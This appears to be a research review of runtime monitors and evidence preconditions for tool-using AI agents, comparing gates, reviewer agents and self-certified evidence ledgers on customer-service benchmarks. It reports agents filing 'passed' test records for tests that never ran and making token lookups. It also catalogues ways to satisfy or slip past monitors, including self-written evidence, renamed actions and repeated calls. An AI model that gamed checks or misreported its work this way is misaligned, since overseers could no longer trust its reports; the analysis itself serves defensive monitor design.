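On MCP-Universe, a benchmark of real-world tools, preconditions rejected 17.6% of all tool calls: 4.1% for missing facts or steps, 8.4% for invented values or identifiers, and 5.1% for badly formed requests. So less than a quarter of the rejections were for acting too early.

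The store is simpler than a trace but holds less information. An entry doesn't record when ToolGate added the fact or which call supplied it, so a rule about a fact's age or origin would need extra entries for that information. Barke and Murali suggest keeping two records, one of evidence and its origin and one of goals and progress. In their refund sketch, the monitor's state lists established facts and a pending requirement to verify that the returned item has arrived.

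Agent-C and *LEANGUARD* can query the company's data themselves instead of relying on the agent's findings. One of Agent-C's rules allows a refund only to the original payment method or to a gift card, and a read-only function compares the proposed method with the one on record. An agent that guesses the method correctly will pass, even if it never looked it up. The refund then counts as unsupported under Lin and colleagues' criterion, though the money goes to the right place. The approach works only for facts that a program can look up, and whether C2 is a duplicate may be a matter of judgement.

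A direct query can also test a looser condition than the policy sets. The written policy mentions an *existing* gift card, but the printed rule accepts any payment method whose name contains "gift_card", so some other check has to confirm that the customer has such a card.

### Evidence with a time limit

Evidence can go out of date before the agent acts. Kamath and colleagues rule this problem out by assuming that no other process changes the tools' data. *LEANGUARD* gives each snapshot of the data a revision number. It ties the customer's confirmation to that revision and to the exact proposal, and the confirmation can be used only once.

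A more general solution is metric first-order temporal logic, usually shortened to MFOTL. "First-order" means that rules can refer to data, as in "for every charge c", and "metric" means that they can measure time. A rule with a ten-minute limit would be:

always, for every charge c: refund(c) → once[0, 10 min] lookup(c)

If the agent looks up C2 at 10:00 and proposes the refund at 10:25, the monitor blocks the refund until the agent looks again, even though plain "once" would still be true. The monitor therefore has to store the time of each charge's latest lookup instead of a single bit. A rule that evidence must be between an hour and a day old requires more storage, because the latest lookup may be too recent while an earlier one qualifies. *Multi-Property Temporal Logic Monitoring* (2026) describes monitors that keep a set of marked time points for operators with time limits, whereas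 operators without time limits need only constant storage.

Kekatos and colleagues used MonPoly, an established monitor for MFOTL, to run rules of this kind on recorded agent traces. One of their example rules requires consent to be less than 24 hours old. *LEANGUARD* also supports time windows, and it can restrict "once" and "since" to events that concern the same person, conversation or resource.

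A time limit reduces the risk of stale evidence but does not remove it, because the charge could still change within the window. A company whose systems report such changes can use "since" instead. Otherwise, it has to choose a window, and a shorter window means more repeated lookups.

### Two assumptions behind every design

*LEANGUARD* comes with a machine-checked proof that its program allows a call only when the formal policy does, but the guarantee depends on two conditions that the proof cannot establish.

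These checks depend on every consequential call passing through the monitor. If an agent can run arbitrary scripts, it could use one to send a refund request to the payment system, and the monitor would detect only that a script had run. VIGIL analyzes some common commands and scripts to work out what they do, but Li and colleagues say it does not cover actions hidden inside opaque scripts. LEANGUARD closes this gap by blocking tools whose effects it cannot model, such as general shell commands, though an honest agent might need some of them. Calls to such tools made up 13% of those it stopped in attack runs on DTap, a security benchmark.

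The other condition is that the labels on events are correct. If the monitor labels a failed request as a lookup, it sets the bit for C2, and the rest of the algorithm runs correctly on a false premise. Kekatos and colleagues ran into this when their program searched tool names for "ack" as a sign of approval and matched unrelated Slack tools. Claims in conversation pose a similar risk. Kahani and colleagues record consent only when the application's own consent form or ledger reports it, so a customer who writes "I already consented" does not create a consent event.

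They also tested how labelling errors affect their monitor, which relies on a program to identify the kinds of personal data in each message and call. With perfect labels, none of their test attacks succeeded. When they kept the same rules but made the program miss or wrongly add 10% of the labels in each category, up to 12% of attacks succeeded and the monitor wrongly flagged up to 16% of harmless cases.

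## Do agents behave better when the checks are enforced?

In live tests so far, agents mostly behave better when the checks are enforced. They make fewer forbidden write calls, and in several tests they also complete more tasks. But the gains range from a fraction of a percentage point to tens of points, and some checks have made agents worse at legitimate work.

The number of violations that get through is, on its own, a poor measure of how agents behave. A monitor that blocks every unverified refund reduces unverified refunds to zero even if the agent never verifies anything. It also matters whether a blocked agent then gathers the evidence and finishes the task.

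### One rule on every write call

Lim, Bin Sharudin and colleagues (2026), in *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows*, tested about the simplest possible evidence precondition. Agents handling simulated customer-service tasks for a bank could not run any write call until they had successfully verified the customer's identity. If an agent tried to write too early, a monitor intercepted the call and returned a request to verify. The agent was otherwise the same as the baseline.

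With the rule enforced and DeepSeek-v4-Pro as the model, none of the agent's 467 write calls ran before verification. Without the rule, the agent made at least one early write in 4 of 93 tasks (4.3%). It completed 49.0% of tasks with the rule and 46.2% without it. The team ran each task only once, and when they repeated other conditions, the results varied by up to about three tasks. The rule may therefore not have raised the completion rate, but it doesn't seem to have lowered it much.

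Lim and colleagues tried the hard rule only on DeepSeek-v4-Pro, which was an easy test because that model nearly always verified the customer anyway. Claude Haiku 4.5 made an early write in 41.7% of tasks, but they didn't try the rule on it, so we don't know how well an agent that often skips verification would recover from being blocked. They gave Haiku written instructions instead, which cut early writes to 15.6% of tasks, but its success rate also fell, from 25.0% to 15.6%.

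The hard rule raised the average cost of a task from $0.0091 to $0.0224. Lim and colleagues attribute this to longer runs, since a blocked agent has to go back and verify. That explanation seems incomplete, because if the rule intervened in only about 4% of tasks, each of those would have had to cost roughly 35 times the usual amount to raise the average this much.

The same rule failed when the team attached it to the wrong part of the system. They built a second agent around a state machine with phases such as verification, planning and execution. If this agent entered the execution phase without having verified the customer, the code sent it back. But the code sometimes misidentified the phase, and a write call made in another phase wasn't checked. Early writes occurred in 4.4% of tasks, about as often as with no rule. The success rate fell to 20.0%, but the misplaced rule may not have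 caused the drop, because the state machine also limited which tools the agent could use in each phase.

### Checks that look up the facts themselves

In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) put four small programs, which they call gates, in front of the agent's write calls on the 50 airline tasks of τ²-bench. One gate blocks cancellations that break the airline's rules on fares, timing, insurance or flights already flown. A second blocks baggage changes that break the allowance, and a third blocks any change to the number of passengers. The fourth, the read-before-write gate, blocks a write to any record the agent has not read in the current session. None of the gates calls a language model.

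GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 29.6% of 250 runs without the gates and 42.0% with them. When the team repeated the experiment with new random seeds and 750 runs in each condition, success rose from 30.8% to 43.1%, so the improvement is unlikely to be luck. However, the replication used the same 50 tasks, so it doesn't show how well the gates would work on tasks their designers had not worked with.

Blocking can raise success here because the airline's tools carry out any well-formed request, even one the policy forbids. In 78% of GPT-4o-mini's failed runs, the final database was wrong but no tool had reported an error. If a gate blocks a wrongful cancellation that would have ruined the run, the agent still has a chance to do something else. Gates did not help in a small retail test where the tools already enforced their own rules. Successes fell from 40 to 37 out of 64, largely because a bug blocked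 corrected retries.

Reddy and colleagues also compared each blocked call with a reference solution, and counted the block as false if the reference solution made the same call. They then removed gates one at a time from a bundle of these four and a fifth candidate.

| Gate | Blocks | False blocks | Change in success when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 161 | 0 | −2 points |
| Read before write | 90 | 20 | +3 points |
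| Baggage | 42 | 40 | +3 points |
| Passenger count | 9 | 0 | +4 points |

They conclude that the cancellation gate produced almost all of the gain. The removal test supports this only weakly, because removing that gate lowered success by just 2 points. Removing the passenger-count gate, which never blocked wrongly, raised success by 4 points, so differences of this size may be mostly noise. Better support comes from a task in which the customer gives false information to get a forbidden cancellation. Agents with the gates handled it correctly in all 16 runs, while no setup without them did so in more than 1 in 16.

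The read-before-write gate is the closest of the four to an evidence precondition. Its record of 20 false blocks in 90 looks poor, but some of those blocks may be cases where the gate worked as intended. The benchmark counts a block as false whenever the blocked call was correct. The call in a near miss is also correct, and such a gate is meant to stop near misses.

The cancellation gate reads the booking directly, as the queries in Agent-C and *LEANGUARD* do, and doesn't require the agent to have established anything. So the clearest gain in this study comes from the gate checking the facts, and it is little evidence of the value of making the agent check them.

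An agent may also fail to recover after a correct block. On one task, the agent kept making calls that the gate blocked, and it failed all five runs. The gate also returns a reason when it blocks a call, and the study doesn't separate the effect of that message from the effect of the block.

The gates also helped a stronger model, though the evidence is more limited. GPT-5.2 rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the 95% confidence interval for the gain was 0.4 to 20.8 points, and there was no replication.

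Enforcing checks in code can also lower an agent's overall success. Kang and colleagues ran GPT 5.4 on the airline tasks with guards from ToolGuard, the program that Rabinovich and colleagues used to find near misses. The share of successful runs rose from 86.5% to 96.9% on tasks where the agent should refuse a change, but fell from 43.3% to 21.2% on tasks where it should make a permitted change. False blocks could explain this pattern, as could correct blocks that the agent failed to recover from. Overall success fell from 64.0% to 57.5%, although the agent became more consistent, succeeding in all four runs on 52% of tasks instead of 46%.

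### A second model that investigates before it approves

ACCORD, a system that Jiang and colleagues built around a second agent, doesn't need anyone to specify the required evidence in advance. When the main agent proposes a write call, the system pauses it and gives the second agent the call, the task and the trace so far. This reviewer looks for relevant facts already in the trace and makes its own read calls to fill any gaps. If it approves the call, the call runs. Otherwise, the system removes the attempt, adds the reviewer's evidence to the main agent's history and has the agent try again.

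In one example, a user asks a shopping agent to order the items on an emailed checklist. The cart already contains three other items from earlier browsing, which the agent will also order unless it opens the cart and notices them. ACCORD also treats declaring a task complete as a write call, so the reviewer has a chance to catch unfinished jobs, such as the payment card deleted from only one application.

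The reviewer is instructed to approve a call if it still can't tell whether the call is correct. After a fixed number of rejections, the call runs anyway.

On AppWorld, ACCORD raised GPT-5-mini's success from 63.7% to 78.0% on the standard tasks and from 42.0% to 62.6% on the harder ones. These figures include the effect of two instructions added to the main agent's prompt, one to inspect actual content instead of assuming values and one to explore the environment before starting.

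| Setup | Standard tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ReAct agent | 63.7% | 42.0% |
| With the prompt to inspect content | 69.6% | 54.2% |
| With both prompts | 72.0% | 60.4% |
| With both prompts and the reviewer | 78.0% | 62.6% |

On the standard tasks, the prompts account for 8.3 points of the gain and the reviewer for 6.0. On the harder tasks, the prompts account for 18.4 points and the reviewer for only 2.2, or about nine of 417 tasks. Most of the improvement on the harder tasks therefore came from telling the agent to look for evidence. The reviewer might have added more if the prompts had not already fixed the easier mistakes, but Jiang and colleagues did not test the reviewer without the prompts.

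ACCORD also helped stronger agents. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose from 88.1% to 92.3% on the standard tasks and from 73.4% to 84.2% on the harder ones, though the published breakdown covers only GPT-5-mini.

Agents succeeded less often when they reviewed calls without looking anything up. Jiang and colleagues adapted Self-Refine, a method in which a model criticizes and revises its own output, so that it reviewed each write call before it ran. Success fell to 60.1% on the standard tasks and 40.1% on the harder ones. The model often rejected actions because of wrong assumptions about the environment. This suggests that a review helps little if it relies on the same guesses as the original call, though the comparison with ACCORD's reviewer isn't clean because Self-Refine also lacked the two prompts.

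The checks increase the number of calls the system makes. By the tenth write call on the standard tasks, the ACCORD system had made an average of 40.2 read calls, compared with 24.3 for the plain agent. Each review also requires more calls to a language model.

### Evidence that the agent certifies itself

Lin and colleagues used SafeActBench to test a lighter system, the SafeAct Contract-Guided Runtime (SCGR). SCGR records the agent's lookups in a ledger. Before submitting an action, the agent writes down the questions that bear on it. For each question, the agent gives a verdict (supported, missing or violated), cites the lookups it relies on and gives an explanation. A program checks that these entries have the right form, that the cited lookups exist and that the action's arguments satisfy the published constraints. The agent can correct an invalid submission once.

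The program doesn't check whether the cited evidence is sufficient. In the refund example, an agent could cite its lookup of C1, mark the amount of C2 as supported, and pass the citation check. The program also lacks SafeActBench's hidden lists of required facts, so it can't distinguish an agent that has finished investigating from one that has stopped halfway.

In one variant, SCGR-EG, the system also collects some evidence automatically when a task needs several write calls. Overall success rose in all ten combinations of model and harness, but in eight of them the gain was only 0.3 to 3.4 points. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, for example, went from 67.2% to 67.6%.

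GLM-5.2 was the exception. In ZCode, its success rate rose from 37.7% to 53.9%, almost entirely because of tasks with several write calls. On those tasks, the rate rose from 12.1% to 58.0% where the calls formed a simple chain, and from 34.1% to 68.0% where their order could branch. On tasks with a single write call, where SCGR-EG has no such automatic collection, it rose only from 32.1% to 33.0%.

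This pattern suggests that fetching the evidence caused the difference. But GLM-5.2 in ZCode also had the most room to improve, since it had reached a write call with some requirement unmet in 80.3% of the chain tasks. In the Inspect harness, the same model gained 23 points on chain tasks and nothing on branching tasks, so automatic collection doesn't always help, even when the agent is weak.

The other variant, SCGR-Select, leaves all the lookups to the agent, and its results vary much more. The table shows success without and with SCGR-Select on the 570 interactive cases, and separately for cases that need one write call and for cases with branching order.

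| Model and harness | All interactive cases | One write call | Several, branching order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 62.6% → 53.5% | 60.3% → 66.4% | 65.9% → 39.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 60.7% → 58.1% | 52.7% → 74.0% | 64.4% → 32.6% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, Qwen Code | 62.1% → 73.7% | 58.8% → 78.6% | 53.8% → 65.2% |
| GLM-5.2, ZCode | 28.6% → 25.8% | 32.1% → 27.5% | 34.1% → 26.5% |

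Three of these four did better on tasks with a single write call, two of them by about 20 points. DeepSeek-V4-Flash in Inspect also improved on those tasks, from 49.6% to 57.3%. So self-certified evidence can help, even though nobody checks its substance. Having to write down the open questions may work like ACCORD's prompts and remind the agent to look.

Claude and GPT lost far more on branching tasks than they gained on single actions. SCGR requires the agent to submit a complete plan, with placeholders for results it hasn't seen yet, which may be harder than acting step by step. Only 88.8% of GPT's runs finished, which also explains some of its loss.

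### Steps that no write call depends on

All of these checks run at or just before a write call or a final submission. In their telecom audit, Kang and colleagues looked for what checks at this stage miss. The audit also covered an agent under PolicyGuard, which uses a language model to check each proposed write call against a list of requirements, taking the whole conversation into account. When PolicyGuard blocks a call, it reports to the agent what is missing.

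Each condition had 160 runs. Without a guard, 79 runs ended correctly, and the agent followed every required step in 28 of those. With PolicyGuard, 88 ended correctly, but the agent followed every required step in only 21 of them. The drop from 28 to 21 could be chance. Still, there is no sign that PolicyGuard reduces the number of runs that end correctly even though the agent skipped a required step.

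This is probably because much of telecom support involves no write call by the agent. The agent has to diagnose the fault, tell the customer which setting to change, and confirm that the change worked. If it skips the diagnosis and gives the right instruction by luck, there is no write call for the guard to check.

Kang and colleagues state the point as a theorem. A run's first deviation is the first event after which the run can no longer be completed in line with the procedure. Even a check that never makes a mistake guarantees a valid procedure if and only if it runs before every first deviation that could occur. A guard that runs only on write calls meets this condition only if every possible first deviation is a write call.

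PolicyGuide, the researchers' own system, turns the policy into a graph of steps. After each customer message, a separate language model works out which steps the conversation has completed and tells the agent which comes next. With PolicyGuide, 90 of the 160 runs ended correctly and followed every step. The system adds about $0.40 to the cost of a conversation.

On 19 telecom tasks that required a permitted change, an agent with both the graph and an outside verifier succeeded in all four runs on 13 tasks. With the graph in its prompt but no verifier, it did so on only one, the same as an agent with no help. An agent with an outside verifier that worked from the original policy text also did so on only one. Prompting accounted for most of the improvement on AppWorld's harder tasks but almost none here, possibly because a long procedure is difficult to keep track of over many messages.

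PolicyGuide, however, is advisory. It removes the first unauthorized write call after each customer message but lets further attempts through until the customer writes again, so an agent can get past it by repeating the call. Its schedule also doesn't satisfy the theorem, because the agent may take several actions between two customer messages.

Guards on write calls are better suited to preventing forbidden writes. On airline tasks where GPT 5.4 should refuse a change, it refused in all four runs on 75% of tasks without a guard and on 100% with PolicyGuard. In a separate test, simulated customers lied to obtain forbidden changes. They succeeded in 20.0% of attempts without a guard, 12.5% with PolicyGuard and 8.7% with PolicyGuide.

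### What separates large gains from small ones

A check can only help directly in runs where it intervenes. Reddy and colleagues express this as

overall gain ≈ share of tasks where a gate fires × gain on those tasks.

In the main experiment, a gate fired on 26 of the 50 tasks, and success on those tasks rose by 19.2 points. That accounts for 10.0 points of the overall 12.4-point gain. The rest came from tasks where no gate fired, and it may be noise. On eight tasks chosen because they often led to rule violations, the gain was 30 points. A company whose agent seldom breaks a rule should expect a much smaller gain from enforcing it, at least in completed tasks.

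The starting failure rate depends on the simulated customer as well as the model. Lim and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-Flash wrote before verifying in 32.0% of tasks with one simulated customer and in 10.4% with another. Written instructions seemed to prevent most of the early writes with the first customer but made no difference with the second. Real customers may behave differently from either simulated one.

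In Claude Code, SCGR-EG raised Claude Opus 5's success on single-action tasks only from 60.3% to 60.8%. A low starting rate of acting too early can't explain this small gain, because the model often acted too early on these tasks and had plenty of room to improve. A more likely explanation is that SCGR-EG had no way to recognize an unfinished investigation.

Knowing what evidence an action needs may therefore matter more than whether code or a model does the judging. The bank's rule specifies one required check, and the airline gates contain the relevant policy. ACCORD's reviewer isn't told what to check, but works it out from the task and the proposed call, then fetches whatever is missing. SCGR leaves the choice of what to check to the same agent whose judgement is in doubt. The single-action results for SCGR-Select show that the agent sometimes chooses well, but the benefit varies widely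 between models.

We can't tell from these studies how much each factor contributes, because they use different tasks and models and none varies only the judge. A more direct test would be to have a monitor use SafeActBench's hidden lists to block each action until the agent had established the required facts. Comparing success with and without that block would show how much of the problem comes from acting too early. The remaining failures would include agents that made every required lookup and still took the wrong action.

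## What counts as meeting a precondition emptily?

An agent meets an evidence precondition emptily when it satisfies the wording of the rule, but the evidence does not support the action or did not affect the decision. For example, an agent might look up the wrong charge before issuing a refund, or issue a refund that it would have issued whatever the lookup returned.

An exact definition depends on what the rule is for. Lin and colleagues write R(a) for the facts that an action *a* requires, and a single rule usually aims to secure only some of them. The bank's rule that agents must verify a customer's identity, for instance, was never meant to show that a charge is a duplicate. Let R_K(a) be the facts in R(a) that a rule K is meant to secure. An action *a* that K is meant to govern meets K emptily if K allows *a* and at least one of these is true:

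- The agent did not establish every fact in R_K(a) before *a*.
- The agent would still have taken *a* if the evidence had contradicted it.

An agent that properly verifies the customer's identity and then refunds the wrong charge has made a mistake, but it has not met the identity rule emptily.

Empty satisfaction is roughly the reverse of what Rabinovich and colleagues call a near miss, in which the agent reaches the right outcome without doing a required read. In most cases of empty satisfaction, the agent does the read, and the outcome may be right or wrong.

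### Seven ways to pass

The simplest way to meet a precondition emptily is to look up the wrong object, such as another charge or another user's authorization. An agent can also look up the right object but get an error or an empty result, which leaves a lookup in the trace but no evidence. *TraceGrant* (2026), a security framework for agents, handles both cases by treating every query result as an ordinary observation at first. A result becomes evidence only if it answers an open requirement and comes from the required tool, with the right query conditions and field type, so a lookup of C1 would remain an observation about C1.

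Evidence can also be out of date by the time an agent acts on it. Barke and Murali describe a calendar agent that checks someone's availability early in a conversation and schedules the meeting much later. Kekatos and colleagues tried their 24-hour consent rule on logs they wrote for the test. The same data export passed when the user's consent was 12 hours old and failed when it was 48 hours old.

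Evidence that is accurate, current and about the right object may still not be enough to support the claim. If C2's record shows an eligible charge of $49.99, C2 could be a duplicate of C1, or the customer could have bought the same thing twice. Similarly, Brömme (2026) points out in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* that a recorded human approval can show that someone approved an action under a particular policy, but not that the person understood all the consequences.

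Sometimes the evidence is strong enough but contradicts the action, as when a lookup shows that C2 is not eligible and the agent refunds it anyway. Barke and Murali propose a rule that an agent should not act on a belief once later evidence in the same trace has contradicted it.

An agent can also supply the evidence itself. In another of Barke and Murali's examples, the evidence is the agent's own remark that a product has the "clicky switches" a customer asked for. A monitor that reduces calls to simple labels may not detect this. Kekatos and colleagues examined a run with four calls: a database search, a read, a call named "confirm_for_deletion" and a deletion. Their program recorded the third call as an approval and discarded its other details, so the reduced trace does not show whether a person confirmed anything.

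Finally, the agent may take the action under another name. If it refunds a customer with a tool for adjusting balances, and the monitor labels the call "adjustment", the refund rule never applies. Kekatos and colleagues sorted tools into five classes of risky action by searching their names for keywords. This method found 84% of the class labels that people had assigned to 54 tool names. The researchers also replayed 483 recorded attacks from STAC, a benchmark in which a series of harmless-looking steps leads to a harmful one. In 136 of these attacks, the final action, such as changing a spam rule or a calendar entry, was outside all five classes.

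### The refund under three contracts

Suppose a company wants to ensure that C2 duplicates C1, that it is eligible for a refund, and that its amount is $49.99. It considers three contracts:

- **Any lookup:** the agent has attempted some lookup.
- **Right charge:** a lookup of the charge to be refunded has succeeded.
- **Right values:** a successful lookup of that charge in the last ten minutes returned "eligible" and the amount to be refunded.

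The billing record has fields for status and amount but no field that shows whether a charge is a duplicate. The monitor also counts reading a case file about C2 as a lookup of C2. All events happen within ten minutes unless the table gives times.

| Problem | Trace | Any lookup | Right charge | Right values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong object | Looks up C1: eligible, $49.99. Refunds C2. | pass | block | block |
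| Failed lookup | Looks up C2: timeout. Refunds C2. | pass | block | block |
| Stale | Looks up C2 at 10:00: eligible, $49.99. A colleague refunds C2 at 10:05. The agent refunds it again at 10:25. | pass | pass | block |
| Too thin | Looks up C2: eligible, $49.99. Never looks up C1. Refunds C2 as a duplicate. | pass | pass | pass |
| Contradictory | Looks up C2: not eligible. Refunds C2. | pass | pass | block |
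| Self-written | Writes "C2: eligible, $49.99" in a case file and reads it back. Refunds C2. | pass | pass | pass |
| Mistyped | Looks up nothing. Credits the customer $49.99 as a balance adjustment. | pass | pass | pass |

The any-lookup contract allows all seven traces. Requiring the right charge stops two of them, and requiring the right values stops two more. The table has one trace for each problem, regardless of how often agents fail in that way, so it doesn't show what share of real failures each contract would prevent.

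The three traces that pass every contract need different repairs. If the monitor accepted only the billing system as a source, the self-written trace would contain no lookup, and every contract would block it. This changes what the monitor labels as a lookup without changing the contracts' logic. The mistyped trace needs a better label for the action. The trace with thin evidence is harder to fix. The company could require a lookup of C1 as well, but two matching records might still describe two real purchases, so somebody has to judge what they mean.

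The right-values contract would also have missed the stale evidence if the agent had acted at 10:08, within the ten-minute limit.

### Which of these is vacuous truth?

In logic, a rule of the form "if A then B" is vacuously true when A never occurs. In the refund contracts, A is the refund and B is the earlier lookup. Only the mistyped trace passes vacuously in this sense, because it contains no event labelled as a refund.

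Researchers who study business processes call the event that triggers a rule its activation. In a rule that *a* must come before *b*, the activation is the later event, *b*, as *Mining Constraints from Reference Process Models for Detecting Best-Practice Violations* (2024) explains, so the activation of a refund rule is the refund. *Explain, Adapt and Retrain* (2023) describes each activation as either fulfilling the rule or violating it. In the other six traces, the refund activates the any-lookup contract and the lookup fulfils it, so the contract did apply, though the lookup may be worthless.

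The two problems need different fixes. A company can deal with a worthless lookup by adding conditions to B, such as requiring the right charge or a recent result. But no condition on B will stop the mistyped refund. Even a rule that a manager must approve every refund would allow it, because the monitor detects no refund to apply the rule to.

A rule in *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) can also be vacuously true. It requires every identifier, file path and number in an agent's final answer to appear in the output of some tool, so an answer that contains none of these passes automatically. This is harmless when the agent has good reason to refuse a question, but an agent that refused every question would also always pass.

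### Does each part of the rule do any work?

Engineers who verify hardware and software encountered vacuous truth long before language-model agents existed. They use model checking, which searches all of a design's possible behaviours, to test rules such as "every request must be followed by an acknowledgement". If a fault prevents the design from ever sending a request, the design still passes. In 1997, Beer, Ben-David, Eisner and Rodeh described a way to detect such results, and Kupferman and Vardi later extended it to a much wider range of rules.

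The test replaces one part of a rule with "true" or "false", whichever makes the whole rule harder to satisfy, and checks the system again. If the system satisfies the stricter rule too, the replaced part did no work. The any-lookup contract is:

always (refund → once lookup)

Replacing "once lookup" with "false" gives always (refund → false), which means no refund ever occurs. If the system satisfies this, the contract never applies. Replacing "refund" with "true" gives always (once lookup), which means every run starts with a lookup. This could happen if the surrounding program automatically fetched the customer's latest charge at the start of each session. The contract could then never block a refund, and the company would learn this from the test before relying on the contract.

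*A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* applies the idea to a set of rules alone, without a system to check them against. If one rule forbids all refunds, for example, another rule about what must precede a refund has no effect. Some vacuity is harmless, like that of a refund rule in a session where nobody wants a refund. *Vacuity in practice*, by Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, cites studies in which the people verifying a system did not consider every detected vacuity a problem.

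Nobody has a model of everything a language-model agent might do, but a company can run the replacement test on its recorded traces. If "no refund ever occurs" is true of the traces from a month in which the company paid refunds, the traces are labeled incorrectly. The AgentDojo traces that Kekatos and colleagues replayed show a related problem. Their rules forbid certain actions without an earlier approval, but none of the 6,899 runs contains an approval event. Replacing "approved earlier" with "false" would therefore leave every verdict unchanged, so on those runs the rules simply ban certain types of action.

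Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, carries the test over to the behaviour of trained agents. The agent in one example crosses a grid to reach a goal without falling into a hole. If it enters a square marked "act", it must later visit one marked "reset". Two paths reach the goal in eight moves. One passes through "act" and then "reset", while the other avoids "act". To test the reset requirement, Bacchiani supposes that a reset is impossible, which turns the requirement into "never enter act". The path that avoids "act" satisfies this stricter rule, so the reset requirement did no work on it. The other path breaks the stricter rule, so on that path the reset was needed. Bacchiani scores a trained agent by the share of its successful runs in which the requirement did no work:

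vacuity = 1 − Pr(the requirement was needed | the run satisfied the rule).

Suppose a company applied this test to the any-lookup contract and the seven refund traces. The stricter rule, "no refund ever occurs", is true only of the mistyped trace, so the test would flag only that one. It would classify the lookup as needed in the other six, including the one where it timed out. This is correct in that those refunds would have violated the contract without some lookup, but it doesn't show that the agent needed the lookup to reach its decision.

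The replacement test changes the rule but not the trace, so neither it nor any other analysis of the contract can show whether an agent's decision depended on a lookup. Testing that requires changing what the lookup returns and running the agent again.

### Available, sufficient and relied on

Three questions about evidence are easy to confuse: whether it was available to the agent before the action, whether it supported the action, and whether the decision depended on it.

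A monitor can check availability by searching the trace. To check support, it also needs a list of the facts that the action requires and a way to compare them with the evidence. The trace doesn't show reliance, which depends on what the agent would have done with different evidence.

Brömme's model helps avoid confusing the three, because under it anyone who cites a record must state which property the record is supposed to establish, by what mechanism, on what assumptions and with what limitations. If the logging works, a logged lookup of C2 can support the claim that the agent's program received the billing record at 10:00. The billing record must also be accurate for the lookup to support the claim that C2 was eligible. Neither claim shows that the agent issued the refund because C2 was eligible.

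The agent's own explanation doesn't prove that it relied on the evidence either. *Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) warns that a language model's explanation may be incomplete, constructed afterwards, or unfaithful to the process that produced the output. An agent that writes "I refunded C2 because the billing record shows that it is eligible" may have read the record but based the refund on the customer's claim.

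An agent can rely on evidence that doesn't support its action, or have adequate support without relying on it. An agent that looks up C1, finds $49.99 and refunds C2 for that amount has relied on its evidence, but the evidence was about another charge. An agent that looks up both charges, finds everything in order and would have paid anyway has adequate support but did not rely on it. The right-charge contract catches the first problem but not the second, because the second agent's trace matches that of a careful investigation.

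Barke and Murali put requirements of this sort in a separate category. One of their examples is that an agent's output should be independent of content from a source known to be unreliable. They call this a counterfactual property, or hyperproperty, which is a property of several runs compared with one another. Reliance on evidence has the same structure, except that the decision should change when the source does. A monitor that reads one run at a time cannot make this comparison.

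### Careless or strategic?

An agent might look up C1 and then refund C2 because it has confused the charges, or because it has worked out that any lookup will unlock the refund. The monitor computes its verdict from the trace and the proposed call, so the verdict is the same in both cases. The definition of empty satisfaction doesn't mention intent either.

Brömme lists several possible causes of policy violations by agents, including malicious objectives, misconfiguration, hallucination, over-optimization and faulty tools. Some cases are neither careless nor strategic. Bacchiani's default learner stores estimates of how much reward each move will bring and gradually improves them. It could settle on the path that avoids "act" without representing the reset requirement as something to evade. Similarly, a language model rewarded for passing a check could develop a habit of making perfunctory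 lookups.

The cause still matters to whoever writes the contract, because a block rate measured on careless agents can greatly overstate the protection against strategic ones. Suppose a careless agent's failures are spread evenly over the seven traces in the table. The right-values contract would block four sevenths of them, but an agent that had learned how the contract works could use only the other three traces and never be blocked. The block messages that show a careless agent what it forgot to check also show a strategic agent the least it has to provide.

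Comparing many runs with and without the contract could help distinguish confusion between C1 and C2 from token lookups made to satisfy a monitor. The confusion should be about as common either way, but the agent has no reason to make those lookups when no monitor requires them. Even so, a token lookup that appears only under the contract could be a trained habit rather than a plan.

### The expert who already knows

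Elkoussy and Perez show the value of a required lookup by comparing two runs of an agent that answers questions about computer code. In one run, the agent searches the code, reads a file and answers. In the other, it gives the same correct answer from memory, without looking anything up. A rule that requires the search and the read easily distinguishes the two. It is harder to detect an agent that knows the answer, makes the required calls only because it has to, and then gives the answer it would have given without them.

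The same thing can happen with a refund. Suppose an agent examined both charges an hour ago and correctly remembers that C2 is an eligible duplicate. The right-values contract requires a fresh lookup, so the agent makes one as a formality. The record shows what the agent expected, and the agent issues the refund.

Under the definition above, whether this is empty satisfaction depends on what the agent would have done if the record had shown that a colleague had already refunded C2. If the agent would have stopped, it relied on the lookup, however confident it was beforehand. Similarly, a pilot who expects every item on a checklist to be in order still relies on the checklist if they would stay on the ground after a bad reading. If the agent would have issued the refund regardless, it met the precondition emptily, even though its belief was true and the customer was owed the money.

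This case is also why the definition is based on contradictory evidence rather than missing evidence. If the lookup had returned nothing, a confident expert might well have gone ahead from memory. A test that only withheld the record could therefore make the expert look indifferent to evidence, even though a contrary record would have stopped it. Lin and colleagues' experiments include both missing and contradictory evidence.

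An agent's compliance can be empty even when its existing knowledge justifies the refund, because "empty" describes how the agent met the rule. The rule exists because memory can be wrong, and Elkoussy and Perez point out that answering from memory fails silently when memory and the environment diverge. If an expert agent's memory is wrong in 2% of cases and it ignores what it looks up, it will propose a mistaken refund in 2% of cases, the same as if it had skipped the lookup.

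The monitor may still stop some of those refunds. Under the right-values contract, it blocks the refund if the record shows C2 as ineligible, whatever the agent believes, so the payment depends on the evidence even if the agent's decision doesn't. The agent's indifference does little harm for facts the monitor can test, such as the status and the amount. It does more harm when the question is whether C2 duplicates C1, because the only safeguard there is the agent's reading of the two records.

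## Have agents been seen passing checks with shallow, ignored or fabricated evidence?

Yes, but most of the evidence is indirect. Agents on one software project filed "passed" records for features they had never tested, and some research agents have learned in training to call search tools without using the results. Most other studies had no monitor checking for evidence, but they show agents that looked something up and then ignored what they found or trusted a bad source. A monitor that required only the lookup would have let those agents act.

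### Records of tests that never ran

*Nidus* (Gorinevski, 2026) describes the most direct case. Nidus is a system for controlling how AI agents develop software. It keeps a project's requirements, design and test evidence in one structured file. To mark a feature as delivered, an agent proposes a change to this file, and a program accepts the change only if the new version satisfies every rule. Agents from the Claude, Gemini and Codex families used this process to build Nidus itself, which is about 100,000 lines long.

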